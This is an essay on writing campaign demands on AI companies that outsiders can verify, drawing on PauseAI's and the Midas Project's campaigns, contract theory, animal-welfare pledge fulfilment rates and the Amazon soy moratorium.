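# Writing demands on AI companies that outsiders can check

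## What a campaign demand is and when outsiders can check it

A corporate pressure campaign is an organised attempt by outsiders to change what a company does by making it worse for the company to carry on than to change. Campaigners pick a company, announce what they want from it, and then try to influence the people it depends on, above all customers but also employees, investors and legislators. Tyler Johnston, who worked at the animal-welfare group The Humane League before founding The Midas Project, credits The Humane League and Mercy For Animals with winning promises from virtually all US food companies to give up eggs from caged hens. The groups threatened to show customers how far a particular company fell short of what they already expected. A demand, or "ask" in campaigners' slang, is what campaigners publicly ask a named company to do. A pledge is what the company publicly promises,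 whether or not anyone campaigned for it.

Several groups have applied the method to artificial intelligence. PauseAI, which protested in London in February 2026, wants a pause in the development of the most powerful systems. The Midas Project is a nonprofit that monitors technology companies and publicises the corners they cut. Johnston sat on PauseAI's board when he launched the Midas Project. The Future of Life Institute grades nine AI developers on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), hoping the comparison will put reputational pressure on them.

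These groups and the companies share some vocabulary. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term has no agreed boundary, and companies can use that. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a technical safety report for its new GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" since OpenAI's own reasoning systems beat it on many benchmarks, as Fortune reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). A model card, or system card, is the document a developer publishes about one model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A safety framework is a policy that a company publishes in advance for all its models, covering which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the company has said will call for stronger safeguards.

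### The five parts

A demand is checkable if a stranger with no access to the company could work out, on a given day, whether the company has met it. That takes five parts:

1. Who acts. This means one named company with the power to do the thing. "The AI industry" cannot miss a deadline.
2. What it does. The demand has to name an act, such as publishing a document or delaying a release. An attitude or a priority won't do.
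3. By when. Either a calendar date or an event that outsiders can see happen.
4. What evidence will be public, and where it will appear.
5. What counts as failure, including the awkward cases where the company acts late, acts in part, or does something similar to what the campaign wanted.

Failure needs its own entry because a company can respond to a demand without either meeting or refusing it. This happened in the Midas Project's first major campaign, which targeted Cognition, a startup founded in late 2023. Cognition makes Devin, a coding agent that can browse the web and write and run software by itself. Johnston could find no safety policy published by Cognition, and the company did not return his emails. The Midas Project called on it to release an "industry-standard evaluation-based safety policy", roughly a commitment to test the product for dangerous abilities and act on the results.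 Cognition instead issued an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a product. Writing to potential funders, Johnston called this "some response" and judged that the campaign had not yet been strong enough. The demand named an actor and, more or less, an act, but it set no date and did not specify whose policy was the "industry standard", so no one could ever say that Cognition had failed to meet it.

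The difference shows most easily in two invented sentences. The vague one is "AI companies should be open about the safety of their models." The precise one is "Google DeepMind will post the results of its dangerous-capability tests for each new Gemini model on its public model-card page, no later than the day on which members of the public can first use that model; if the results are not there when that day ends, it has failed." (Dangerous-capability tests examine whether a model could, say, help somebody carry out a cyberattack.)

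| Part | Vague sentence | Precise sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Nobody in particular | Google DeepMind |
| What it does | "Be open", which almost any statement would satisfy | Posts the results of a stated kind of test |
| By when | No date | The day of first public access |
| Public evidence | None | A page that anyone can load and save |
| Failure | Nobody could establish it | Public access without posted results at the end of the day |

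A single line of results might satisfy the precise sentence, and the sentence doesn't ensure that the tests are good. But two people who disagree about Google DeepMind's virtues would have to agree on whether the company had complied, at least if the page is empty.

PauseAI's demands on Google DeepMind fall somewhere between these two sentences. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model almost a month after the public could use it. *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), PauseAI's subsequent open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, makes three demands of the company: that it define "deployment" so that a publicly accessible model counts as deployed, publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which government agencies and independent third parties tested the model, and when.

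All three demands name the actor and an act that would leave a written record. None has a due date, though the demand about testers is tied to each release. The demand for a timeline is also weak because it asks for a schedule rather than the reports themselves. Google DeepMind could meet it by announcing that reports will follow within a year of release. Adding a maximum delay would have fixed this, as would demanding the reports by a stated day. The demand for a definition is stronger than it looks because it would settle in advance when the reporting period starts. Without a definition, a company could choose when a model counts as "deployed" and therefore when its report is late.

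### Why companies prefer the vague kind

Johnston made this argument in 2023, soon after leading AI companies made voluntary pledges at the White House. Food businesses, he wrote, will happily say that they are "committed to animal welfare" and will strive to give their animals healthy and happy lives. They are much more reluctant to say that they will meet the cage-free guidelines of UEP (United Egg Producers, an industry body), because that promise exposes them to liability. Only the promise to meet the guidelines can turn out to be false. He worried that many of the AI companies' pledges at the time, including those made at the White House, looked more like the promise to strive.

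Johnston also had a rough model in which a company gives in when it expects resisting the campaign to cost at least as much as meeting the demand. He called this an oversimplification based on his own experience rather than on statistical work, but it explains fairly well why vague pledges appeal to companies. A vague pledge costs almost nothing to keep, and it still ends the campaign if it satisfies the public.

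The same model gave him a reason to doubt that the cage-free method would transfer to AI. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays a small, limited premium on one ingredient. An AI company that slows down to add safeguards may fall behind in a race whose prize it believes to be enormous, and no ordinary campaign could threaten it with a loss of that size. He became less sure of this after an exchange with another writer, since even a small disruption hurts a company in a tight race, which gives campaigners leverage too. Neither argument has much evidence behind it, but both suggest that an AI company will resist precise, burdensome demands more than a food company would, and will be more tempted to settle for vague promises.

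A commitment can be vague without being evasive, however. Johnston's other complaint was that the campaigners themselves lacked specifics. A company cannot meaningfully commit to outside audits until somebody has worked out what the audits consist of, who conducts them and which models they cover. Animal groups had faced a similar problem with chickens. They wanted food companies to use slower-growing breeds but did not know which breeds were best, so they secured pledges to use, by 2024, whichever breeds the certifier G.A.P. approved after research that was still under way. Such a pledge specifies the actor and the date, and leaves the missing detail to a body that the company does not control.

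Johnston wanted a counterpart for AI, a trusted certifier that would approve tests. A company could then promise to run those tests on every new frontier model and publish the results. In 2023 he knew of no such certifier. He said the lack of detail was both a risk to watch for and a reason to think such campaigns less promising. But he added that waiting also has a drawback, because good safeguards take time to identify and become harder to impose in the meantime.

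### What the parties know and what a stranger can prove

Economists who study contracts have a more exact account of what goes wrong with a loose promise. Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on incomplete contracts. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), the published version of his prize lecture, he observes that real contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things", and asks who has the right to decide about the missing things. In his example, a power plant is built next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. Hart's answer is that whoever owns the asset decides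 whatever the contract leaves open.

A pledge on AI safety works the same way, but the other side has less protection. The company owns the model, employs the testers and runs the website, so it decides whatever the pledge leaves unspecified, such as what counts as deployment, which tests belong in a report, and whether GPT-4.1 is a frontier model. Hart's power plant can buy the mine, but campaigners can't buy Google. Without a law, they have only the other remedy he mentions, a better-written contract.

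A long, detailed demand can still leave out something important. Hart's joint work on private prisons found that governments' contracts with prison companies had detailed clauses on food, hygiene, health care and education, but left large gaps on guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A contractor could therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaching the contract. Similarly, a campaign that demands a forty-page safety report may get every section it asked for and still miss a weak spot that none of them covers.

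The most useful idea in this literature for drafting a demand is the difference between observable and verifiable actions. Economists call an action observable if the parties to a deal can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a third party such as a judge. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to Hart's prize, separates the ways a contract on somebody's conduct can break down: the other side may not see the action, it may see the action but have been unable to describe it properly beforehand, or it may have done both and a court still cannot confirm what happened. Hart's own example is a mine's cost of producing coal, which both contracting firms may know but neither can prove to an outsider.

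The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode includes one fact that is verifiable and one that was only observable in the economists' sense. The gap between public access and the first safety report is verifiable because both events left public traces, so readers can count the days without trusting PauseAI or Google. The identity of the outside testers was only observable, because Google and the testers knew it but nobody else could confirm that the testers existed, let alone what they had examined. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025) records that Google's first report did not mention external testing, and that the version of 28 April 2025 referred to "third party external testers" without any detail about who they were. After British lawmakers had taken up the complaint, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the UK government's AI Security Institute and other third-party testers had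 checked the model. This gave outsiders one name, but they still had only the company's word about work they had not seen.

Theorists have tried to find ways to prove private knowledge to outsiders. In a scheme that Hart describes, a mine's manager announces her cost and the power plant may challenge it. If it does, she pays a fine to a third party and then gets the chance to supply coal at a price halfway between her figure and the plant's. If she accepts, she shows that her stated cost was too high, because at that cost she would lose money on the sale. Hart says he knows of no case in which anyone has used this mechanism. It also needs a signed contract and somebody to collect the fines, and a campaign has neither. A campaign can, however, insist that the people who know the fact, whether company staff or outside testers, publish it under their own names.

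Campaigners use "observable" more broadly than economists do, to describe any action that leaves a trace people outside the company can examine. This is close to what Hart would call verifiable, and from here on the word has the campaigners' meaning. A campaign has no judge, so the people who check its claims are journalists, customers, prospective employees or scorers at the Future of Life Institute, who will spend perhaps ten minutes on the question. Evidence that takes longer than that to understand probably won't settle a public dispute.

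### What checkable demands are for

The most obvious use of checkable demands is that they let a campaign end. A commenter on Johnston's launch post argued that the real target of animal-welfare campaigns against catering companies was the hospital or university that bought the catering. Johnston disagreed, and offered as one test of a target which institution "has the power to end the campaign by adopting the demands". A company has that power only if both sides can tell when it has adopted them. If they can't, a company that complies can't show that it has, and on Johnston's cost model it then has little reason to comply, because giving in doesn't bring relief.

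Demands that outsiders can check also let a company earn credit, because a company that meets a dated demand can point to the demand, the date and the document. Companies can earn credit in the Future of Life Institute's Index too, but it is less clear how. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth and from a D to a D+, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received an F. Seven experts set the grades by judging 37 aspects of each company's conduct from public documents and a voluntary survey, so a company that wants a better grade cannot be certain which act would earn it.

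Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. According to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), it promised to test its models rigorously, to consider the results of independent evaluators "as appropriate" and to be fully transparent about the process, including any government involvement. PauseAI said that Google's late report and its missing account of external testing violated the "spirit" of a commitment. It also said that Google had "explicitly violated" a commitment by not stating whether governments took part in the testing, even after reporters asked. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. Readers have no good way to settle the dispute over the late report, because "as appropriate" leaves the judgement to Google and PauseAI's account of the pledge gives no deadline for a report. If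 the pledge had set one, PauseAI could have pointed to the missed date instead of appealing to the pledge's spirit.

A company can also withdraw or rewrite a pledge before it comes due, and so never technically break it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Axios interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built anything durable to replace it (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Outsiders could see the retreat because the earlier pledges were in writing. A campaign that wants to judge whether a company kept its pledge therefore needs to save a dated copy of the wording and say at the outset that withdrawing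 the pledge counts as failing to keep it.

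## What happened to dated animal-welfare pledges

Campaigners for safer AI borrowed much of their method from animal-welfare groups, and many of the deadlines those groups set have now passed. Two of their demands make a good comparison because some of the same groups pressed them on some of the same companies. The cage-free pledge commits a food company to stop using eggs from caged hens. The Better Chicken Commitment (BCC), which ten animal-welfare organisations launched in 2017, covers chickens raised for meat and requires several changes, including a switch to slower-growing breeds. Companies have kept most of the cage-free pledges that have come due but hardly any of the BCC ones.

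### What each pledge required

ChickenWatch, a public database of these pledges, sums up each one in a line or two. The chocolate maker Ferrero promised to be "100% cage-free in Mexico by 2025". The American diner chain Denny's promised to "meet or exceed" the BCC's standards at its US restaurants by 2024. Both lines name a company, a place and a year, but anyone who wants to know whether Denny's succeeded has to look up the standards. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence on corporate campaigns from March 2026, lists five:

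- lower stocking density, meaning fewer birds in the same space
- enriched housing
- humane slaughter
- slower-growing breeds
- compliance that a third party has verified

BCC signatories also "must publicly disclose and update their progress annually against all criteria," according to Compassion in World Farming, a charity that tracks the commitment.

Cage-free pledges vary in which egg products they cover. Hilton's pledge for Japan covers whole eggs, liquid egg and egg used as an ingredient, while SPAR Austria's covers only eggs in their shells. But both depend on whether the hens live in cages. *Better for Animals*, a review by the charity assessor Animal Charity Evaluators, suggests that this makes cage-free pledges easier to enforce, because compliance depends on whether a piece of physical equipment is present. The requirements of the Better Chicken Commitment (BCC) are harder to see.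 For example, a shopper can't tell from a photograph of a chicken wrap whether the meat came from a slower-growing breed.

### How trackers decide that a company has kept its pledge

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups founded by The Humane League, publishes a yearly count of the cage-free pledges that companies have kept, with the underlying data on ChickenWatch. Each entry can include a saved copy of the policy, the deadline, the countries covered, a link to any progress report and a status. The alliance's *Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022) uses three statuses. "Fulfilled" means the company has completely met the pledge, "Reporting" means it has partly met it, and "Not Reporting" means it has published nothing about its progress.

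According to Faunalytics, groups confirm that a company has fulfilled its pledge by checking its website or reports, asking a supplier whether it sells the company higher-welfare products, or relying on a third-party audit. They don't always do all three, so a pledge may be listed as "Fulfilled" just because the company announced success and nobody had reason to doubt it. A company listed as "Not Reporting" may have done the work without saying so, though most companies that had spent years changing their suppliers would presumably want to mention it.

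Trackers also have to decide which substitutes count toward a pledge. In February 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026) congratulated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and railway stations, on sourcing 100% cage-free eggs worldwide. In Asia the total was 62% physical cage-free eggs and 38% credits, which let a company offset caged eggs in one place by supporting cage-free production elsewhere. The company disclosed the split, and credits may well help farmers in countries where supply is thin, but someone who read only "100% cage-free" would probably not expect them. A campaign that wouldn't accept offsets needs to say so in its demand.

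### The fulfilment rates

For several years the egg results looked excellent. Companies had kept 85% of the pledges due by 2020 when the Alliance counted in April 2021, and 88% of those due by 2021 a year later. By July 2025 they had kept 92% of those due by 2024, according to Sarfas (2025), *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, written for The Humane League. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* puts the number of companies behind that figure at 1,147. Sarfas thought this record boded well for the more than 1,000 pledges due in 2025. She also wrote that the vast majority of companies with 2024 deadlines had finished on time, but the 92% doesn't show this, because a count taken in July 2025 includes any company that finished late but before July.

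Companies did much worse at meeting 2025 deadlines. Using ChickenWatch data from February 2026, Faunalytics found that companies had kept 64% of cage-free pledges and 6% of Better Chicken Commitment pledges due by 2025. Of the companies that had made those Better Chicken Commitment pledges, 76% had published nothing about their progress.

| Pledges | Date of count | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free, due by 2020 | April 2021 | 85% |
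| Cage-free, due by 2021 | April 2022 | 88% |
| Cage-free, due by 2024 | July 2025 | 92% |
| Cage-free, due by 2025 | February 2026 | 64% |
| BCC, due by 2025 | February 2026 | 6% |

The 64% flatters the companies whose pledges fell due in 2025, because it mixes them with older pledges that companies had nearly all kept. It is possible to separate them roughly. Animal Charity Evaluators counted 1,116 cage-free pledges with a 2025 deadline, and Faunalytics gives a rate of 93% for the older pledges as of February 2026. If each of the Alliance's 1,147 companies made one pledge, then:

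- pledges due by the end of 2025: 1,147 + 1,116 = 2,263
- kept in total: 64% of 2,263, or about 1,448
- kept from the older group: 93% of 1,147, or about 1,067
- kept from the 2025 group: 1,448 − 1,067 = 381, or 34% of 1,116

Rounding the number of pledges due in 2025 to 1,000 gives an estimate of 31%. Roughly a third seems fair, but the two sources count differently. The 1,147 figure is a count of companies, whereas Animal Charity Evaluators counts pledges and notes that one company can make several. If the 1,147 companies had made 1,400 pledges, the estimate for the 2025 group would fall to 28%. All of these rates also give a café chain the same weight as a supermarket, which matters when a campaign reaches its overall verdict.

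An earlier count of only the pledges due in 2025 makes the estimate more believable. In September 2025, with over three months to go, companies had kept 175 of the 1,116 pledges (16%), were reporting progress on 298 (27%) and had published nothing on 643 (58%). If the estimate of a third is right, the number kept roughly doubled over the next five months.

Companies missed the date in different ways. According to Open Philanthropy's *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat* (2025), Walmart backtracked first and blamed its customers and suppliers. Kroger followed, and Target waited until it could point to bird flu and high egg prices. Albertsons and Marriott kept publishing their progress but quietly removed the promise to reach 100%. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) records that two food manufacturers,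 Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods, removed their policies and stopped reporting.

Other companies kept the promise only where it was easier to keep. The Alliance praised Unilever in August 2025, but by November 2026 Unilever had said it would end its worldwide cage-free commitment, according to an advocates' press release carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026). Unilever reported 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, for 2023, was 7%. Kraft Heinz now has a commitment only in North America and Europe, and says it will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability of cage-free eggs" elsewhere. Sodexo has given itself until 2035 in countries where supply is still developing. When a pledge says "worldwide" without a figure for each region, a company can report strong averages for years before anyone asks about a particular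 region, such as China.

### The UK restaurants that left the chicken pledge

In February 2026 eight hospitality companies responsible for 18 major UK brands withdrew from the BCC together. They included Nando's, Burger King UK, the owner of Wagamama and the company behind KFC and Pizza Hut. The Ecologist's *Food brands break Frankenchickens promise* reports that KFC signed in 2019, Nando's in 2020 and Burger King in 2021, all with a 2026 deadline. These pledges were not yet due, so the 6% does not reflect the withdrawals. The largest group of BCC pledges, more than 350, falls due in 2026 and has yet to be counted.

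The companies replaced the BCC with their own scheme, the Sustainable Chicken Forum, which doesn't require a change of breed. They mostly cited supply and the environment. Food Ingredients First's *“Frankenchickens” resurrected* reports the Forum's claims that slower-growing breeds emit more greenhouse gases, need more water and could reduce poultry production across Europe by up to 44%. The Forum also said that the supply of these breeds had not grown significantly. According to a 2022 study by Wageningen University & Research, they made up 5% of farmed chickens in the UK.

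Cost is also part of the dispute. The Humane League UK accused the companies of protecting their profit margins, while the chief executive of the trade body UKHospitality talked about soaring demand and "acute chicken supply pressures". Faunalytics considers breed the biggest sticking point in the UK because slower-growing birds cost producers more.

Compassion in World Farming, The Humane League UK and the RSPCA replied with an open letter. In it, they pointed out that "there are timeline extensions available" to companies that might struggle with the 2026 date (Waddell, 2026, *NGOs call out companies for backtracking on Better Chicken Commitments*). Campaigners also argued that the Forum's environmental case left out benefits of slower-growing birds, such as lower mortality and antibiotic use, and that Marks & Spencer and Waitrose were already expanding supply. The Humane League UK said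 the companies had done nothing to change breeds since signing.

The supply argument is partly right. KFC reportedly buys less than 4% of the UK's poultry and supermarkets buy roughly 70%, so no single restaurant chain could have changed what farmers raise. But supply doesn't grow until buyers place orders, and these eight companies showed they could act together when they left the pledge.

The Humane League UK has since told its supporters that it overestimated how quickly pledges would lead to change on chickens, especially on breed, without widespread public pressure. It had based its BCC strategy largely on its cage-free campaigns, in which companies had turned promises into practice fairly quickly. In its January 2026 survey of 754 people chosen to represent the UK population, a large majority said that chicken welfare mattered to them, but far fewer knew about fast-growing breeds or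 considered them when shopping. The group now sees this lack of awareness as a major bottleneck.

The Humane League UK also reports real changes since 2017. By its figures, about 80% of UK production now keeps birds at 30 kilograms of chicken per square metre, whereas about 95% used to keep them at 38. Around 95% of chickens now have natural light and enrichment, which the vast majority lacked before. Slower-growing breeds have only risen from 4–5% to around 10%. The stocking figure relies on information from the industry, and The Humane League UK's belief that these changes were unlikely without its campaign is a judgement made without a comparison group. Even so, farms appear to have made large changes to space and light under a pledge that a strict scorer would mark as broken.

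### Whether the pledges changed anything on farms

A fulfilment rate shows whether companies did what they had promised, but not whether they would have done it anyway. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012, although it still allows larger "enriched" ones, and ten US states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. Open Philanthropy reports that even laggards such as Walmart and Kroger have cage-free shares of at least 25%, but says this may be mainly due to state laws.

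The best evidence on this point comes from a study of 44 countries over 13 years, which Faunalytics summarises. On average, each additional cage-free pledge was linked to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in cage-free housing, after the researchers accounted for legislation. If the effect added up, a hundred pledges would go with a rise of 3.5 points. In one respect this is better evidence than a fulfilment rate, because it concerns how farmers house hens and doesn't depend on companies' announcements about themselves.

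However, Faunalytics goes too far in calling this clear evidence that pledges drive change. Companies may be more willing to promise cage-free eggs in countries where farmers are already converting their barns or shoppers already want the eggs. Accounting for legislation doesn't rule this out. The result also concerns pledges whether or not companies kept them, so it can't show how much the deadlines contributed.

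There is better, though circumstantial, evidence that campaigns cause companies to make pledges. In 2018 the charity evaluator Founders Pledge found that many large companies had announced cage-free pledges right after campaigns targeted them, that some announcements were joint press releases with advocacy groups, and that pledges largely stopped in periods without campaigns. Faunalytics treats this as suggestive because nobody has compiled a database of which companies campaigners targeted, when, and with what tactics. Researchers would need one to compare targeted companies with similar ones that campaigners had left alone. AI campaigns are recent enough that campaigners could start keeping such a record now.

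### One change or several

The simplest explanation for the gap between 64% and 6% is that the cage-free demand was easy to meet and the BCC demand was not. Many companies signed both pledges, so the gap can't be explained by only unreliable companies signing the BCC. The restaurant chain Just Salad has kept its cage-free pledge, but ChickenWatch lists it as "Not Reporting" on the BCC pledge it made for 2024. The Open Wing Alliance praised the food manufacturer Conagra over eggs, but Conagra is also listed as "Not Reporting" on chicken. In January 2026 the Alliance (2026) commended Wagamama, Yum! Brands (owner of KFC) and Restaurant Brands International (owner of the Burger King brand) for good progress on eggs. A month later their UK restaurants left the BCC.

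Cost per unit doesn't obviously explain the gap either. US egg producers put the extra cost of cage-free housing at 8% to 19% or more, and global estimates for BCC chicken run from 6% to 22%. The ranges overlap, although egg producers can apparently recover more of the cost through higher prices. The egg and chicken pledges also differed in more than the number of changes they required, which makes them harder to compare. Egg campaigns started years earlier and were backed by laws in Europe and parts of the US.

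It still seems likely that bundling did harm. A company that has met four of the BCC's five requirements hasn't met the BCC, so KFC got little credit for the nearly half it said it had met. The bundle also let the companies use one unpopular requirement, on breed, as a convenient reason to leave the whole agreement.

A drafter can avoid this by writing each part as a separate demand with its own date. Compassion in World Farming already reports progress that way. In 2023, the producer Fileni reported 28% on breed and 19% on stocking density. If the demands are split, though, companies may do the cheap parts, collect the praise and ignore the hard one. Animal groups insist that the suffering of fast-growing birds can't be fixed without changing the breed, so breed matters most to them. A campaign like theirs should make the hard part its main demand, so that progress on the others can't be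 mistaken for success. An AI campaign that wants both a published test report and a delayed release faces the same choice, since the report costs a company far less than the delay.

A standard with many parts can succeed. The whole Dutch chicken industry has met one that goes further than the BCC, and Faunalytics attributes this to cooperation along the supply chain.

### Who controls the supply

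Most food companies don't own the farms, so they rely on suppliers to produce the eggs or birds they promise. Target's 2016 pledge included this condition, promising cage-free eggs by 2025 "pending available supply", according to a reader comment on Open Philanthropy's article.

Supply and price were weak excuses for missing cage-free egg pledges. In a survey of major US egg producers, 49% expected no cage-free shortages in 2025 or 2026, and nearly all the rest expected only brief ones. Open Philanthropy also compared prices at Target. At a Chicago store, the cheapest dozen cage-free eggs cost $4.69 and the cheapest caged dozen cost $2.99. In Michigan, where shops may not sell caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. This suggests much of the premium was the retailer's choice.

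Companies had a stronger excuse for missing their pledges on slower-growing chickens. Early pledges left the choice of breeds to an outside certifier, so it was clear which breeds counted. But approval didn't ensure that farms raised those breeds, and companies have kept only about one in twenty of the Better Chicken Commitment (BCC) pledges due by 2024.

When a result depends on somebody else, the demand should include the step that the company controls. A restaurant chain depends on suppliers for its chickens, but it can sign a supply contract for a stated volume by a stated date and say publicly that it has done so. AI companies don't depend on anyone else for some demands, such as publishing their own test results. An external evaluator, however, may lack the staff or time to run a test, so the campaign can ask the company to give a named evaluator access by a certain date and treat the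 evaluator's report as a separate matter.

### Reports before the due date

Sarfas argues that publishing progress periodically keeps companies accountable to their own timelines. It may, but companies that are doing well also have more reason to publish, so the link between reporting and success doesn't prove that reporting helps. KFC published an annual progress report on chicken welfare in 2023 and still left the BCC.

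Interim reports do give campaigners warning that a pledge may be missed. In September 2025, companies had published no progress on more than half of the cage-free pledges due that year, and campaigners had little time left to act. The BCC's annual reporting duty should have exposed the same problem years earlier, yet three-quarters of the companies whose pledges were due by 2025 have published nothing. Including the duty in the standard wasn't enough, because companies lost so little by ignoring it.

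A few companies set interim targets as well as final deadlines. SPAR Austria's cage-free pledge for four neighbouring countries included cutting caged eggs by 10% a year from 2018, with a final deadline of 2025. The Brazilian fast-food chain Mini Kalzone promised to switch half of its shell eggs to cage-free in 2019 and the rest by 2025. Journalists can check milestones like these in the first year, while the company can still catch up. A demand can also state that a missing progress report counts as a failure on the day it was due, whatever the company later says about its final target.

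## What environmental campaigns learned about baselines and monitoring

People who track egg and chicken pledges rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. Environmental campaigners can sometimes check for themselves, because satellite images show a cleared forest even if nobody reports it, and anyone can sample a river downstream of a factory. They have also had longer to learn which wording holds up in a dispute.

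Much of the wording concerns time. A cut-off date is the day after which an act counts as a breach. A baseline is the recorded starting point for measuring later change. Interim dates mark steps toward a final target, as with SPAR Austria's yearly cuts in caged eggs. Some schemes also use public removal, in which the keeper of a pledge register publicly marks the companies that let their pledges lapse.

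### A cut-off date for Amazon soy

In 2006 a Greenpeace campaign linked soy farming to deforestation in the Amazon, and the major soy traders responded with a pact, known as the soy moratorium, not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after a fixed date. Poultry World's *Grain traders abandon Soy Moratorium as tax incentives end* (2026) gives that date as 22 July 2008. Brazilian law lets farmers in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their land, so the traders were also refusing soy that farmers had grown legally.

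The rule depends on whether a particular plot was still forest on a particular day, regardless of the farmer's permits or the trader's intentions. But that day fell two years after the pact began, so soy from land cleared in between was acceptable. A cut-off date in the future is worse because it rewards anyone who hurries to clear land before it arrives. Drafters can avoid this by choosing a date that has already passed.

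To check traders, monitors compared satellite maps of forest clearing with maps of where soy was growing. If soy appeared on land that had lost its forest since the cut-off, the pact barred traders from buying from that farm, and auditors checked whether any had. The Soy Working Group, which ran the pact, published reports on the results. Satellite images couldn't show who bought the crop, and a farmer could in principle sell it through a neighbour with a clean record.

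Greenpeace credits the pact with cutting the share of new soy on deforested land from 30% to 4% by July 2025, while Brazil's soy production tripled, according to Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy*. Greenpeace campaigns for the pact, and its figure measures where soy grows rather than how much forest survives. If soy farmers took over old pasture and ranchers cleared new forest for their cattle, the share would fall without much benefit to the Amazon. A July 2026 study in the journal Science is more useful because it estimated the effect on forest. It found that the pact reduced deforestation in areas at risk by 35% in its first decade without hurting productivity, as Sá Pessoa (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws*. Government policy also affected deforestation in these years, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the researchers separated the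 two effects.

The pact broke down anyway. In August 2025 officials at CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against about 30 trading companies and two trade associations. Farm groups had complained that the pact was a collective boycott by buyers, who imposed conditions beyond the country's forest law. CADE ordered the companies to suspend the pact or be fined 250,000 reais a day, according to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), a summary by the Brazilian law firm Lefosse. It also ordered the working group to stop its audits, stop publishing reports and take its documents off its website. A court blocked the order within days, and in November a Supreme Court judge froze all the cases.

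A Mato Grosso tax law then drove major traders out of the soy moratorium, which the competition case had not done. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, removed tax benefits from companies that joined such pacts. Four days later the traders' association, Abiove, announced that it was leaving. Bunge, Cargill and Amaggi also gave up their commitments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). Abiove said that the pact had "fulfilled its historic role".

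On 12 August the Supreme Court held that the pact was constitutional and ordered CADE to drop its case, but it also upheld the state tax laws (for details of the vote, see Agência Brasil's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* (2026)). Greenpeace Brazil's legal coordinator, Angela Barbarulo, saw an "apparent contradiction" in the ruling, according to Independent en Español's *Supremo Tribunal de Brasil respalda leyes que hundieron la moratoria*. CADE closed the case for good on 7 October. Traders are free to keep the pact, but the biggest ones have left, and states may withhold tax benefits from any that return. The Science study estimated that ending the pact could lead to as much as 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over the next decade.

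None of this shows that the monitoring failed. In Johnston's cost model, Mato Grosso made it more expensive to keep the pledge than to drop it, and better wording would not have prevented that. AI companies are competitors too, so a joint promise to hold back a release could draw the same complaint as in the competition case. Asking each company for its own pledge reduces this risk but loses the benefits of joint monitoring, since soy traders working separately would each watch only their own suppliers and duplicate much of the work. Either way, a campaign should keep its own copies of the monitoring reports, because an official order nearly took the soy reports offline.

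### Interim dates and discharge data for clothing brands

Before launching its Detox campaign in July 2011, Greenpeace took wastewater samples from two large textile suppliers in China. Its investigators worked at night as well as by day because factories were known to discharge at night, when regulators weren't looking. They found hazardous chemicals and traced the factories' customers, who included Nike and Adidas. Puma signed up within two weeks of the launch, and Nike and Adidas followed by the end of August.

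Greenpeace's *Toxic Threads* asked brands to phase out all toxic chemicals from their products and supply chains by 1 January 2020. It also asked them to disclose, at least once a year, what their suppliers' factories discharged, chemical by chemical and facility by facility. Because lawyers could argue over what "all toxic chemicals" meant, the campaign started from a list of 11 priority groups, such as phthalates and heavy metals. Each brand had to adopt a list of substances that its suppliers could not use at any stage of manufacturing, along with timelines for eliminating them and target levels for wastewater.

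Some brands also accepted earlier dates for particular chemicals. Marks & Spencer promised to meet the whole demand by 2020 but to phase out PFCs, the chemicals that make rainwear repel water, by 1 July 2016, so campaigners could check that part three and a half years before the main deadline. Greenpeace also ran its own checks, ranking fashion brands in 2013, 2015 and 2016, and retailers in 2015 and 2017. Suppliers posted their wastewater results on a public platform.

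The demand for data from each facility addressed a problem in some Chinese industrial parks, where many factories send their waste to one treatment plant that discharges it through one pipe. Greenpeace sampled the outflow from such a park and found chemicals that cause cancer or disrupt hormones, but it could not connect them to any single factory, let alone to a brand. Data from each factory solves this only if somebody takes the samples before the waste mixes.

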